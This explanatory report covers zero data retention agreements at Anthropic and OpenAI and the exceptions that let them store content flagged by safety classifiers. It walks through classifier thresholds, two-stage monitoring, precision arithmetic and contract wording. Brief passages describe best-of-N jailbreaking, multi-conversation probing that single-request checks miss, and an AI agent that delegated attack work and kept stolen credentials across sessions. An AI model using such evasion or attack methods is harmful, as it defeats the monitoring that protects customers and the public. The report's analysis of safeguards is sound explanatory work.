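# How AI Providers Keep Safety-Flagged Content Under Zero Data Retention Terms

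## What zero data retention promises and what it leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement in which an AI provider promises a business customer not to store its prompts or the model's outputs after returning a response. Businesses that handle confidential material ask for it, and they usually need the provider's approval. It applies mainly to the API, through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, and not to consumer chat apps. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and the GPT models, both offer it.

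Many zero data retention (ZDR) agreements contain a flagged-content exception, which lets the provider keep prompts and outputs that its safety classifiers have flagged. Both companies run these classifiers, which are automated models that score prompts and outputs for signs of prohibited use. A classifier flags content that may break the provider's usage policy, the list of prohibited uses that customers accept by contract. No person has reviewed the content when it is flagged, and the classifier may be wrong.

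### One request under two sets of terms

Suppose a bank's software sends a loan agreement to a model and asks for a summary of the borrower's obligations. Under ordinary business terms, safety classifiers score the exchange, and the provider keeps a copy after returning the summary. By default, OpenAI records API traffic in abuse monitoring logs to detect and investigate misuse. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy.

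The 30-day retention period is a maximum. *API and data retention*, Anthropic's developer documentation, describes conversation content as not retained by default except with the company's most capable models. Both statements can be true if Anthropic often deletes content before the limit, but a customer on ordinary terms would be wise to plan for the full 30 days.

Under ZDR, the same bank's request is handled the same way until the summary goes out. The model still has to read the agreement, and classifiers still score the exchange. But once Anthropic has returned the answer, it does not store the prompt or the response "at rest", meaning on disk or in any other lasting storage. OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse monitoring logs and treats the API's "store" option as false, even if a developer sets it to true.

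Zero data retention rules out lasting copies of the text, but small traces can remain after the model answers. Providers speed up repeated prompts by caching some of the model's intermediate calculations. Anthropic holds this cache in memory and deletes it promptly when it expires, while OpenAI may keep an encrypted version for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model.

Safety systems can therefore check each exchange only once. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing ZDR-compatible checks evaluate every interaction individually. If a classifier passes a request on Monday, nobody at the provider can reread it on Friday in light of the account's later activity, because the text no longer exists.

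### What there is to store

ZDR is mainly a promise about the content of a request, which here is the loan agreement and its summary. A request can also leave other data behind.

Zero data retention (ZDR) can leave out classifier results, the scores or labels that a classifier produces. A provider can store these without the text they describe, as Anthropic does under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. For chats that its classifiers have flagged, Anthropic keeps the scores for up to seven years and the inputs and outputs for up to two. OpenAI treats classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content, while its ZDR exclusion refers to the content. A provider may therefore be able to tell, years later, that a request looked like an attempt to write malware, but be unable to find out what the request was.

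OpenAI groups account and billing metadata under "system data," which covers account details, usage statistics, billing information, and support requests. Providers need some of this data to send invoices, and it shows how much a customer used the service without revealing what the customer wrote.

Some features also need to store data in order to work. If the bank uploads a file for the model to use again tomorrow, the provider has to keep that file overnight. OpenAI calls such data "application state" and treats it separately from the abuse monitoring logs. It offers approved customers a second setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which excludes nearly all content from the logs but leaves the features that depend on storage working.

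### The exceptions

The easiest way for a customer to leave ZDR by accident is to use a feature that stores data. Anthropic's ZDR does not cover uploaded files, batch processing (which keeps jobs for 29 days) or code execution (which keeps data for up to 30 days). Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block requests that use such features. Most of these requests succeed, and the feature's own retention rules apply. For example, recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code to filter the results, so a developer who upgrades the tool and leaves filtering on can unknowingly take a company's searches outside ZDR.

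Whole models can also be ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers with an older ZDR agreement can use these models only if they turn on retention, get special permission, or adopt an arrangement that Anthropic introduced in the autumn.

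The law imposes an exception for apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them and, regardless of the customer's retention settings, keeps any image its classifier marks as possible abuse material for human review. OpenAI must by law report any such material it finds.

Courts can also order a provider to keep data. When The New York Times and other plaintiffs sued OpenAI, a court required the company to preserve consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including material it would normally have deleted within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not affect ZDR customers because the company had stored none of their content. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI continued to hold some of the data from the preceding months. The case is good evidence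 of ZDR's practical value, since a court order can override a contract but cannot preserve data that was never stored. By the same reasoning, a prompt that a provider has kept because of a flag loses this protection.

The two companies differ on the exception for flagged content. Under ZDR, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat or session for up to two years. OpenAI reserves the right to keep flagged text for specific customers and models after written notice. In either case, the customer cannot know beforehand which requests the provider will keep, because that depends on how a classifier labels the text.

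### Storage and training

A provider can promise not to train on customer data and still store it. OpenAI has not used API data to train its models since 1 March 2023, unless the customer opts in, but by default it logs that data for up to 30 days. Anthropic defended its 30-day retention rule in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* by pointing out that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, which addresses concerns about training but not about storage. Even if nobody trains on a stored copy, it can still leak, be seen by a reviewer, or fall under a court order.

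Customers often treat the two worries as one. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that some executives fear their "secret sauce" will reach competitors through the models, or that the AI companies will build rival products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in July 2026 that businesses using AI have to reveal proprietary knowledge on top of the money they spend. Security experts told Forlini that AI companies might learn from how customers operate without training on their data directly, though this is a suspicion about what could happen. A provider with no copy of the data has much less to learn from, so ZDR can appeal even to a customer who fully believes the promise about training.

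### Why customers want the promise and providers want the exception

Much of the resistance to storage from banks, hospitals and law firms comes from their duties to the people whose confidential information they hold. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers while designing its newer arrangement, and they told the company that letting another firm hold their data means notifying all their own customers and amending contracts. They also objected to outsiders reading the data, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These businesses already have staff with the necessary training and clearance, which reviewers at an AI company lack.

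Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for organisations that must comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. The arrangement permits storage under safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs, and Anthropic tells these organisations that they do not also need ZDR. A hospital that insists on zero retention may therefore be doing more than the law requires.

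From July to November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses to AI providers, then watched for attempts to use them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the test found leaks from at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours, and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. Resellers on a marketplace for AI models could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, in some cases despite a zero data retention (ZDR) setting. The test is a strong argument against leaving copies of prompts in storage. It also shows that ZDR is a promise about conduct, so customers depend on every company that handles their requests to keep it, including any intermediary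 they buy through.

Providers have usage policies to enforce, and a score is weak evidence of misuse without the text behind it. Anthropic notes that a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse or clear a false alarm. If the provider hasn't kept the text, it must either act against a paying customer based on the score alone or drop the matter. The exception for flagged content is meant to prevent this by letting the provider keep the text.

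Some misuse spans several exchanges. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about the weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. An honest system administrator might ask either question. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, handed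 attack work to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

This testimony runs against the companies' commercial interests, even if they would like to see more of their customers' data. Anthropic predicted in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", but it went ahead anyway. Forlini reports that many companies were angry and that OpenAI saw a chance to win them over. OpenAI could have told those companies that checks on single requests were good enough, but it said that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. It previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which automatically monitors related requests together and keeps the content from OpenAI's staff. Anthropic followed in November with an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Metz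 reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that EFS customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses but can do so in their own cloud storage.

The flagged-content exception is older and more limited than either system. It keeps only what looked suspicious at the time, so it might keep neither conversation in Houze's example. It also affects some customers more than others. A security firm that tests its clients' defences, or a laboratory that studies pathogens, writes the kind of text that classifiers flag, so the provider is more likely to keep its confidential and legitimate work. Whether the exception is worth having depends on whether flagged content alone gives investigators enough to work with, and on how much of the zero-retention promise customers lose in exchange.

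## How a safety flag causes content to be stored

Under the flagged-content exception, the amount of a customer's text that a provider keeps depends on how often classifiers flag the customer's requests and how much text the provider stores each time. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their classifiers in some detail, but neither documents its rule for storing content after a flag, so outsiders have to infer it.

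### From score to stored copy

Several classifiers can score a request at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation while the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

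Either the prompt or the model's answer can trigger a safety flag, so an exchange can be flagged even if the prompt looks harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's classifier assesses the prompt first, then keeps reassessing the exchange as the model writes.

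A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent work. For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI set its first classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, and acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses as a result. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how many attacks got through. All these thresholds govern blocking, and neither company documents one for storage.

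Running a large classifier on every request takes a lot of compute, so some systems have two stages. Anthropic's system first screens all traffic with a "probe", which takes little extra compute because it uses numbers Claude already computes while answering. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide the outcome. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a case to a manager. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because a first-stage hit alone does not cause a refusal.

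OpenAI's first tier for ChatGPT agent only sorted content by topic, so a vaccine laboratory's routine work would have triggered it regularly without raising any suspicion of misuse. If the content concerned biology, a reasoning model then judged which category of biological threat, if any, the response fell into. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also says it puts flagged prompts and outputs through a second review, automated or human, to help confirm the first analysis.

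Providers say the least about the next step, storing the text. Under ZDR, Anthropic may keep data that its "automated trust and safety systems" have flagged. Under Safety Retention, an arrangement for specific customers and models, OpenAI may keep content that classifiers detect as potentially violating the usage policy or the customer's agreement. Both companies say "may", so flagged text might not always be stored.

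The wording also leaves open which stage's result counts as a flag. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of it and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a provider handling 10 million requests a day would make 550,000 copies daily if it stored everything the first stage escalated, and 5,000 if it stored only what the full system flagged. The full system's result is the more natural reading, since it would be odd to call an exchange flagged after the second classifier has cleared it, but customers can only infer this from the wording.

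Under ZDR, the provider has to decide whether to save text while it is still in working memory, because the text is gone afterwards. Classifiers that run while the model is answering can flag it in time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists offline detection, alongside the model's own refusals and system-level monitors. Offline detection presumably needs stored text, so it would have little to examine for a customer with ordinary ZDR.

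Some consequences of a flag don't require a stored copy of the content. Anthropic can steer Claude's answer with added instructions, stop the answer, or warn or ban the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been marked as potentially high risk. When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, it said it would receive a narrow signal identifying the type of activity, much like the signals its existing safety systems provide.

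Human review is the last step, if it happens at all. OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content". In 2025, the company tested this process by running two days of traffic from expert testers, who were trying to extract dangerous biological information, through its enforcement system. The system queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. Such persistent probing is an easy case, so the test gives little indication of how many ordinary flags reach a reviewer.

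### How much text one flag keeps

Anthropic describes the unit of stored content as a "chat or session". OpenAI refers to the content its classifiers detect and, for possible child sexual abuse material, to the image. Neither description makes clear where a stored record begins and ends when a customer uses an API.

Even a single request, the narrowest reading, can include a lot of text. Many chat APIs are stateless, meaning the provider keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so the customer's software has to resend the whole conversation each time it adds a message. Anthropic's message threads feature avoids this by holding the conversation in memory, but it is not eligible for ZDR. When the API rejects a message threads request from a ZDR customer, Anthropic advises sending the full conversation instead.

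Suppose an analyst at the bank pastes in the loan agreement with a first question, asks ten more, and then asks how a borrower might hide assets from a lender. A classifier flags this twelfth request, which also contains the agreement, the eleven earlier questions and their answers, and the system prompt (the instructions that the bank's developers attach to every conversation). If the provider keeps the request, it keeps all of this, including text that its classifiers had not flagged an hour earlier and that the provider had already discarded.

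The copy does not include other conversations. If a colleague discussed the same borrower in a separate chat that morning and no classifier flagged it, that text has been deleted, and so has anything the analyst asked in a different chat the day before.

During long automated jobs, software often trims the conversation before resending it. Anthropic offers compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, and context editing, which clears old tool results. A request flagged late in a long job may therefore contain only a summary of the early steps, so the stored record would have gaps, while that of a short chat would be complete.

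If a conversation continues after a flag, each later request still contains the flagged passage. A classifier that reads the full context could well flag it again, leaving the provider with several overlapping copies of the conversation. It is less clear whether Anthropic could rely on the word "session" to keep later turns that no classifier flagged.

### How many flags are correct

A classifier that looks for something rare can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. The share of its flags that are correct is called its precision:

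precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of all requests that break the rules. TPR, the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of those requests that the classifier flags. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The top of the fraction is the share of all requests that are correctly flagged, and the bottom is the share that are flagged at all.

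Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000, break the rules. A classifier with a 90% detection rate would flag 900 of those. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 10,000 of the nearly 10 million harmless requests. Its precision would be about 8%, so if the provider stored every flagged request, about 92% of the stored requests would be harmless.

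If a second classifier checks only those 10,900 flags and passes 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, about 855 true flags and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to nearly 90%. The second classifier also misses 45 violations a day, on top of the 100 missed by the first.

Most of that improvement comes from the assumed 1% false-positive rate. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems), identifies independent errors as the condition for such gains. If the two stages err independently, their likelihood ratios (detection rate divided by false-positive rate) multiply. In the example, the ratios are 900 for the first stage and 95 for the second, so starting odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 8.6 to 1, the same precision of nearly 90%.

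Two classifiers from the same model family that differ only in their prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. In the extreme case, the second gives the same results as the first and adds nothing. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless requests might wrongly flag 30% of those that a similar classifier has already wrongly flagged. Then 3,000 false flags would remain after the second check, and precision would be only 22%.

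Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence on how to avoid this. Their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers. This favours pairing detectors that work in different ways. But they measured agreement on attempted attacks, so it bears more directly on missed misuse than on false alarms about honest work.

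Precision also depends on how often customers misuse the model. If nobody at a bank misuses it, for example, every flag on the bank's requests is false. Providers approve ZDR customers individually, and those customers may well misuse models less than others do. If only 1 in 100,000 of their requests breaks the rules, the same two stages leave about 86 true flags and 100 false ones for every 10 million requests, a precision of 46%.

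### Published error rates

Developers have published error rates for some of the classifiers that look for weapons-related content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports tests of Anthropic's first version, partly on chemistry questions from two standard exam sets, MMLU and the much harder GPQA. The table lists these results with those for Anthropic's later system and for ChatGPT agent.

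| System | What the developers tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2025) | Live traffic | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Anthropic, first version (2025) | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% false positives |
| Anthropic, first version (2025) | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% false positives |
| Anthropic, two-stage system (2026) | Live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% of queries refused |
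| OpenAI, biology topic classifier (2025) | Sample resembling live traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| OpenAI, reasoning monitor (2025) | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

The chemistry results show that a particular customer's false-flag rate can differ greatly from the average. If a laboratory had sent the 2025 system 1,000 questions a day like those in GPQA, the system would have wrongly flagged about 260 of them each day. Newer systems may do better, since *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Scientific customers therefore benefit most when a provider uses a good second stage to check flagged text before storing it, rather than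 storing it based on the first stage alone.

The 0.05% figure includes all queries that the two-stage system refused, rightly or wrongly, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly the same if almost all traffic is harmless.

Even a flag rate this low does not guarantee good precision. It produces 5,000 flags on 10 million requests. If 1 in 10,000 requests were violating, there would be only 1,000 violations, so at most one flag in five could be correct. The hypothetical two-stage system reached nearly 90% precision because it flagged fewer than 1,000 requests. The real precision is unknown because the real base rate for weapons requests is unknown.

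Developers can also accept more flags in return for better protection. An earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system refused less live traffic (0.036%) than the final version, but testers found serious weaknesses in it more often, at about 0.009 per thousand attempts compared with 0.005.

OpenAI's figures are harder to apply to everyday use because OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on borderline cases and on attacks that an earlier version had missed. Violations are much rarer in live traffic than in such a test, which lowers precision, but most harmless requests are much easier to recognise, which raises it. The topic classifier's precision measures something different, because a correct flag means only that the content was about biology.

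### Why blocking rates are a poor guide to storage

A provider doesn't have to store exactly the requests it blocks. A refusal immediately interrupts a paying customer, so the provider has good reason to keep false refusals rare. Customers don't notice when a request is stored, so a provider could use a lower threshold for storage without hearing many complaints. OpenAI's phrase "potentially violating" would allow a lower threshold. But providers also have a reason to store less, because they have to protect every stored copy of a bank's or hospital's data and may have to explain why they kept it.

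Some storage and review decisions depend on more than a single classifier result. Microsoft also considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is, so one mild flag may count for less than repeated serious ones. Under Private Retention, another OpenAI arrangement, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests in addition to flagged content, so some of the stored text may never have triggered a classifier.

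The published rates also cover only a few kinds of harm, while a provider may run many classifiers. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.05% of requests, with no overlap, together they would wrongly flag about 0.5%. A customer sending 20,000 requests a day would then have about 100 stored daily instead of 10. Anthropic's and OpenAI's retention documents don't state a storage rate, so a customer would have to ask which estimate is closer.

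## Anthropic's exception for flagged content

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat or session, the company may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic describes this exception in its developer documentation under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". The exception also applies to Anthropic's arrangement for health data. The only other reason Anthropic gives there for keeping data is a legal requirement.

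The documentation now calls the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" because Anthropic also offers a form of ZDR under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Legacy ZDR covers ordinary API requests and the programming tool Claude Code when developers use it with their company's API key.

A flag affects Legacy ZDR customers most, because Anthropic otherwise stores no copy of their text. A hospital using the health-data arrangement has already accepted some storage under safeguards, so a flag may only mean that Anthropic keeps the text longer.

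### How the wording differs between pages

Anthropic describes the exception in different words on at least four current pages. One is the developer documentation. Another is a help page for ZDR customers, which allows storage where needed to "combat misuse or harm". A general page for all commercial customers gives retention periods. The fourth page, *Zero data retention*, describes the separate ZDR offering for companies that use Claude Code through an Enterprise plan.

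| Page | When Anthropic may keep content | How long it may keep content | Classifier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer documentation | Automated systems have flagged it | Up to 2 years | Not mentioned |
| Help page for ZDR customers | Storage is needed to "combat misuse or harm" | Not stated | Kept, for an unstated period |
| General commercial page | Classifiers have flagged the chat "as violating" the usage policy | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if the chat is flagged |
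| Claude Code on Enterprise plans | The session is flagged "for a policy violation" | Up to 2 years | Not mentioned |

The help page gives Anthropic the most freedom because it doesn't require a flag. If the police warned Anthropic about an account, for example, this wording could let it start storing the account's traffic before any classifier had flagged it. The developer documentation would not allow that without a flag or a legal duty. "Harm" may also cover more than "misuse", such as damage done by an AI agent whose owner broke no rules. Customers have to check their signed agreement to find out which wording applies.

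None of the pages gives a starting point for the two years. Anthropic counts its ordinary 30-day limit from when it receives a prompt or generates an output. The longer period may start then too, or it could start when the text is flagged. The difference is small if a classifier flags the text immediately.

### Whether the seven-year period applies to ZDR customers

No current page expressly applies the seven-year retention period for classification scores to ZDR customers. The general page covers the API and gives that period for the scores of flagged chats, but it mentions ZDR agreements only as an exception to the 30-day deletion rule. The help page confirms that Anthropic keeps classifier results under ZDR but doesn't specify for how long.

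ZDR customers may still count as API customers, in which case the seven-year period applies unless their agreement sets another. In 2024, Anthropic kept classification scores for seven years "for all products", which supports this reading. But on the same page, Anthropic referred zero-retention customers elsewhere for details, so it may not have written the page with them in mind.

The policy on scores for unflagged chats is even less clear. On the general page, the seven-year period applies only to scores for flagged chats, but the help page refers to classifier results without that condition. Anthropic may therefore keep a score for every request a ZDR customer sends. Until Anthropic clarifies this, a cautious customer would assume that it could keep all scores for seven years.

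### How the exception changed from 2024 to 2026

In the earliest version of the exception, from 2024, Anthropic told some enterprise customers that it would not log or store their prompts "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". Anthropic did not give a retention period or mention classifier results, which it added in a later version of the same page.

Anthropic's general page from 2024 applied the two-year period for flagged prompts only to consumer and test products. For business customers, Anthropic deleted prompts and outputs within 28 days unless it needed them longer to enforce its policy or comply with the law. An older, undated statement to the British government, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, gave a fixed period of 90 days for business prompts that "may violate" the policy. By November 2025, Anthropic had listed the two-year period for commercial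 customers too.

Anthropic changed the wording again in 2026. By May, it had expanded "misuse" to "misuse or harm" on the ZDR help page. In June, it still stated in its developer documentation that the exception was for combating usage policy violations and malicious uses of its platform. The two-year period applied if a chat or session was flagged "for such a violation". By 10 November, Anthropic had removed both the purpose and the reference to a violation, so a flag by its automated systems was enough. By early December, it had added the "Legacy" label without changing the exception.

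The November wording is broader because Anthropic no longer has to connect the stored text to a violation, but it is also narrower because "malicious uses" could have included activity that no classifier had flagged. The edit may not have changed what Anthropic stores, since flags only ever marked suspected violations. But customers can no longer cite a stated purpose in that clause when they ask why Anthropic still has their text.

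### Flagged content and confirmed violations

The two-year period applies whether or not anyone confirms a violation. The general page comes closest to suggesting that confirmation is needed, with the heading "Usage Policy Violations" and the phrase "flagged by our trust and safety classifiers as violating our Usage Policy", but that phrase requires only a classifier's flag. The older wording, "may violate", described a flag more accurately.

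Anthropic also does not promise to delete content early if a flag proves wrong, although it could, because "up to" two years is a maximum. It takes a similar approach with Covered Models, deleting their data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

The help page says Anthropic may keep text only where needed to combat misuse or harm, so a customer could argue that Anthropic should delete the text once a flag is cleared. This is a sensible reading, but it helps only if somebody reviews the flag, and none of the four pages requires a review. Anthropic could reply that a request that looks innocent today might matter if the same account sends something worse next month. That is a reasonable case for keeping doubtful text for a while, but it is harder to see why text that was clearly flagged by mistake should be kept for two years.

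The longer Anthropic keeps flagged exchanges, the more of them it holds at once. Suppose flags lead it to store 10 of a bank's exchanges a day. If it keeps each for the full two years, it will eventually hold about 7,300 at any time, compared with 900 under the old 90-day period. If half the flags are false alarms, about 3,650 of the 7,300 will be innocent.

### What the contract allows

The two-year limit does not appear in Anthropic's standard contract. The *Commercial Terms of Service* have no retention clause of their own, and the *Service Specific Terms*, which add rules for particular products, have no retention clause for flagged content. The commercial terms refer instead to Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which governs how the company handles customer data and overrides the main agreement if the two conflict.

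The addendum deals with misuse only in its rules for the end of a contract. Anthropic must then delete all customer data within 30 days, except where it needs to keep some to meet a legal requirement, resolve a dispute or "combat harmful use of the Services". The last exception has no time limit, but it covers only data that Anthropic needs to keep for that purpose. This gives a former customer some grounds to object if Anthropic keeps text that a reviewer has cleared.

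Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required the company to delete customers' personal data within 30 days of a contract's end, with no exception for misuse. On its help pages, Anthropic already reserved the right to keep data in cases of misuse, a broader right than its standard contract gave it. The 2025 addendum added the misuse exception to the contract and extended the deletion promise from personal data to all customer data.

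While a contract is running, Anthropic's authority to keep flagged text rests on more general language. The addendum makes Anthropic a "processor" of personal data, which handles the data on the customer's behalf and follows the customer's documented instructions. Anthropic may process the data to provide or maintain its services, which includes protecting their "security, and integrity". Anthropic can argue that this covers investigating misuse, but a customer can reply that storing text for two years against its wishes is hard to describe as acting on its behalf. A signed ZDR agreement with its own exception for misuse would probably settle this in Anthropic's favour, because the customer would have agreed to the storage.

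The commercial terms also forbid Anthropic to train models on customer content, with no exception for flagged material. In an older statement to the British government, however, Anthropic said it could use consumers' flagged chats to train models for its trust and safety team.

The two-year limit appears only on help and documentation pages. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates its commercial terms, data processing addendum, usage policy, supported regions policy or service-specific terms, but not when it updates those pages, so it could lengthen the period without emailing customers. A customer that relies on the limit should have it written into its signed agreement.

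### Notice, deletion and negotiation

Anthropic does not promise to tell customers when their content is flagged. The addendum requires it to report a security breach within 48 hours, and the commercial terms normally require it to notify a customer before or promptly after a court forces it to disclose confidential information.

Anthropic must also make reasonable efforts to give written notice if it suspends an account. If a flag leads to none of these, Anthropic can store a customer's text for two years without the customer knowing.

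A customer might still find out indirectly that Anthropic has kept flagged content. Anthropic can ask the customer about suspicious activity, and customers must cooperate with reasonable requests under the commercial terms. Under the addendum, customers can also audit Anthropic's compliance at their own expense, normally no more than once a year. An auditor could ask how many of the customer's exchanges Anthropic holds because of flags, although the addendum doesn't guarantee an answer.

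Enterprise customers can choose how long Claude stores their conversations, with a minimum of 30 days, but flagged chats can outlast that setting, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. An administrator who sets a 30-day limit therefore cannot assume that every older chat has been deleted.

The confidentiality clause in the commercial terms gives customers a better basis for demanding deletion. It treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy promptly on request. The clause exempts only data kept to comply with the law and copies in automatic backups. Anthropic added the legal exemption after 2024 but did not add one for misuse, which strengthens the customer's case. The addendum's misuse exception applies once the contract has ended, so a customer may have a stronger claim to deletion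 before then. A separate exception in the customer's ZDR agreement could defeat the claim in either case.

Customers can try to negotiate, because the commercial terms allow amendments signed by both sides. Anthropic already agrees to ZDR customer by customer and offers negotiated contracts for health data. Carahsoft, which resells software to US government agencies, has terms that limit federal customers' obligations under the addendum to complying with federal law. Some buyers therefore get terms that differ from Anthropic's standard wording, though Carahsoft's don't concern flagged content.

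Anthropic is unlikely to give up the exception entirely, since it needs the text to investigate flags. A customer is more likely to get a shorter retention period, notice of each flag once an investigation is over, or a promise to delete text that a reviewer has cleared. Anthropic could grant any of these and still have time to examine a suspicious request.

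## OpenAI's exceptions for flagged content

Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI automatically keeps only images that may show child sexual abuse. Unlike Anthropic, it has no standing exception that lets it keep flagged text. It also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models under two provisions, Safety Retention and Private Retention, and promises written notice before using either.

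### Flagged text under standard ZDR

Suppose the bank analyst sends an OpenAI model the twelfth question, about how a borrower might hide assets from a lender, and a classifier flags it. Under standard ZDR, OpenAI still leaves the text out of its abuse monitoring logs.

OpenAI applies the same exclusion to customers on Modified Abuse Monitoring. The exclusion covers every API endpoint (an address to which software sends one kind of request), so it applies even to features that ZDR does not fully cover. For example, OpenAI may store a ZDR customer's batch job to run it, but under these terms it does not copy flagged text from the job into the logs.

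Flagged text can remain on OpenAI's servers for other reasons. The Responses API, one of the main ways to send prompts to OpenAI's models, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Modified Abuse Monitoring doesn't change that default, so flagged responses may be stored that long too. OpenAI does not specify whether its investigators may read these stored responses. Administrators can also turn off Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR for a single project, which returns that project to ordinary 30-day logging. A company can confirm that ZDR covers all its work by checking the setting for each project.

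In return for these exclusions, OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies and for any legal duty to moderate or report content. This is a burden because the customer may hold the only readable record. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention moves the forensic work to the customer without removing it.

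### Images that may show child abuse

OpenAI still scans submitted images and keeps flagged ones for human review under Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention. Because the classifier only has to detect "potential" child sexual abuse material, OpenAI will probably keep some innocent images too. This is more likely to affect a hospital that sends clinical photographs of children than a bank.

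The scan also covers OpenAI's Computer Use tool, which lets a model operate a computer by looking at screenshots. An AI agent could therefore submit an image that no employee chose, such as a picture on a web page it opened. OpenAI scans whole files but mentions keeping only "the image", so it is unclear what happens to the rest of a document that contains a flagged picture.

American law explains part of this rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes them to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

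The same law expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or scan their content. OpenAI's scanning is therefore voluntary under this law, but OpenAI must report what it finds. A classifier's flag alone may not amount to actual knowledge. A person who looks at the image can confirm whether the flag is right, which is probably why OpenAI keeps a copy for review.

The legal duty to preserve material begins later, when the provider submits a report. The provider must then keep the report's contents for one year, along with any other reasonably accessible files that may give context about the material or the person. It must store them securely and limit which staff can see them. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the period from 90 days and allowed providers to keep the material longer voluntarily. Congress amended the reporting law again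 in December 2025, but the U.S. Code's list of changes shows no change to the one-year period.

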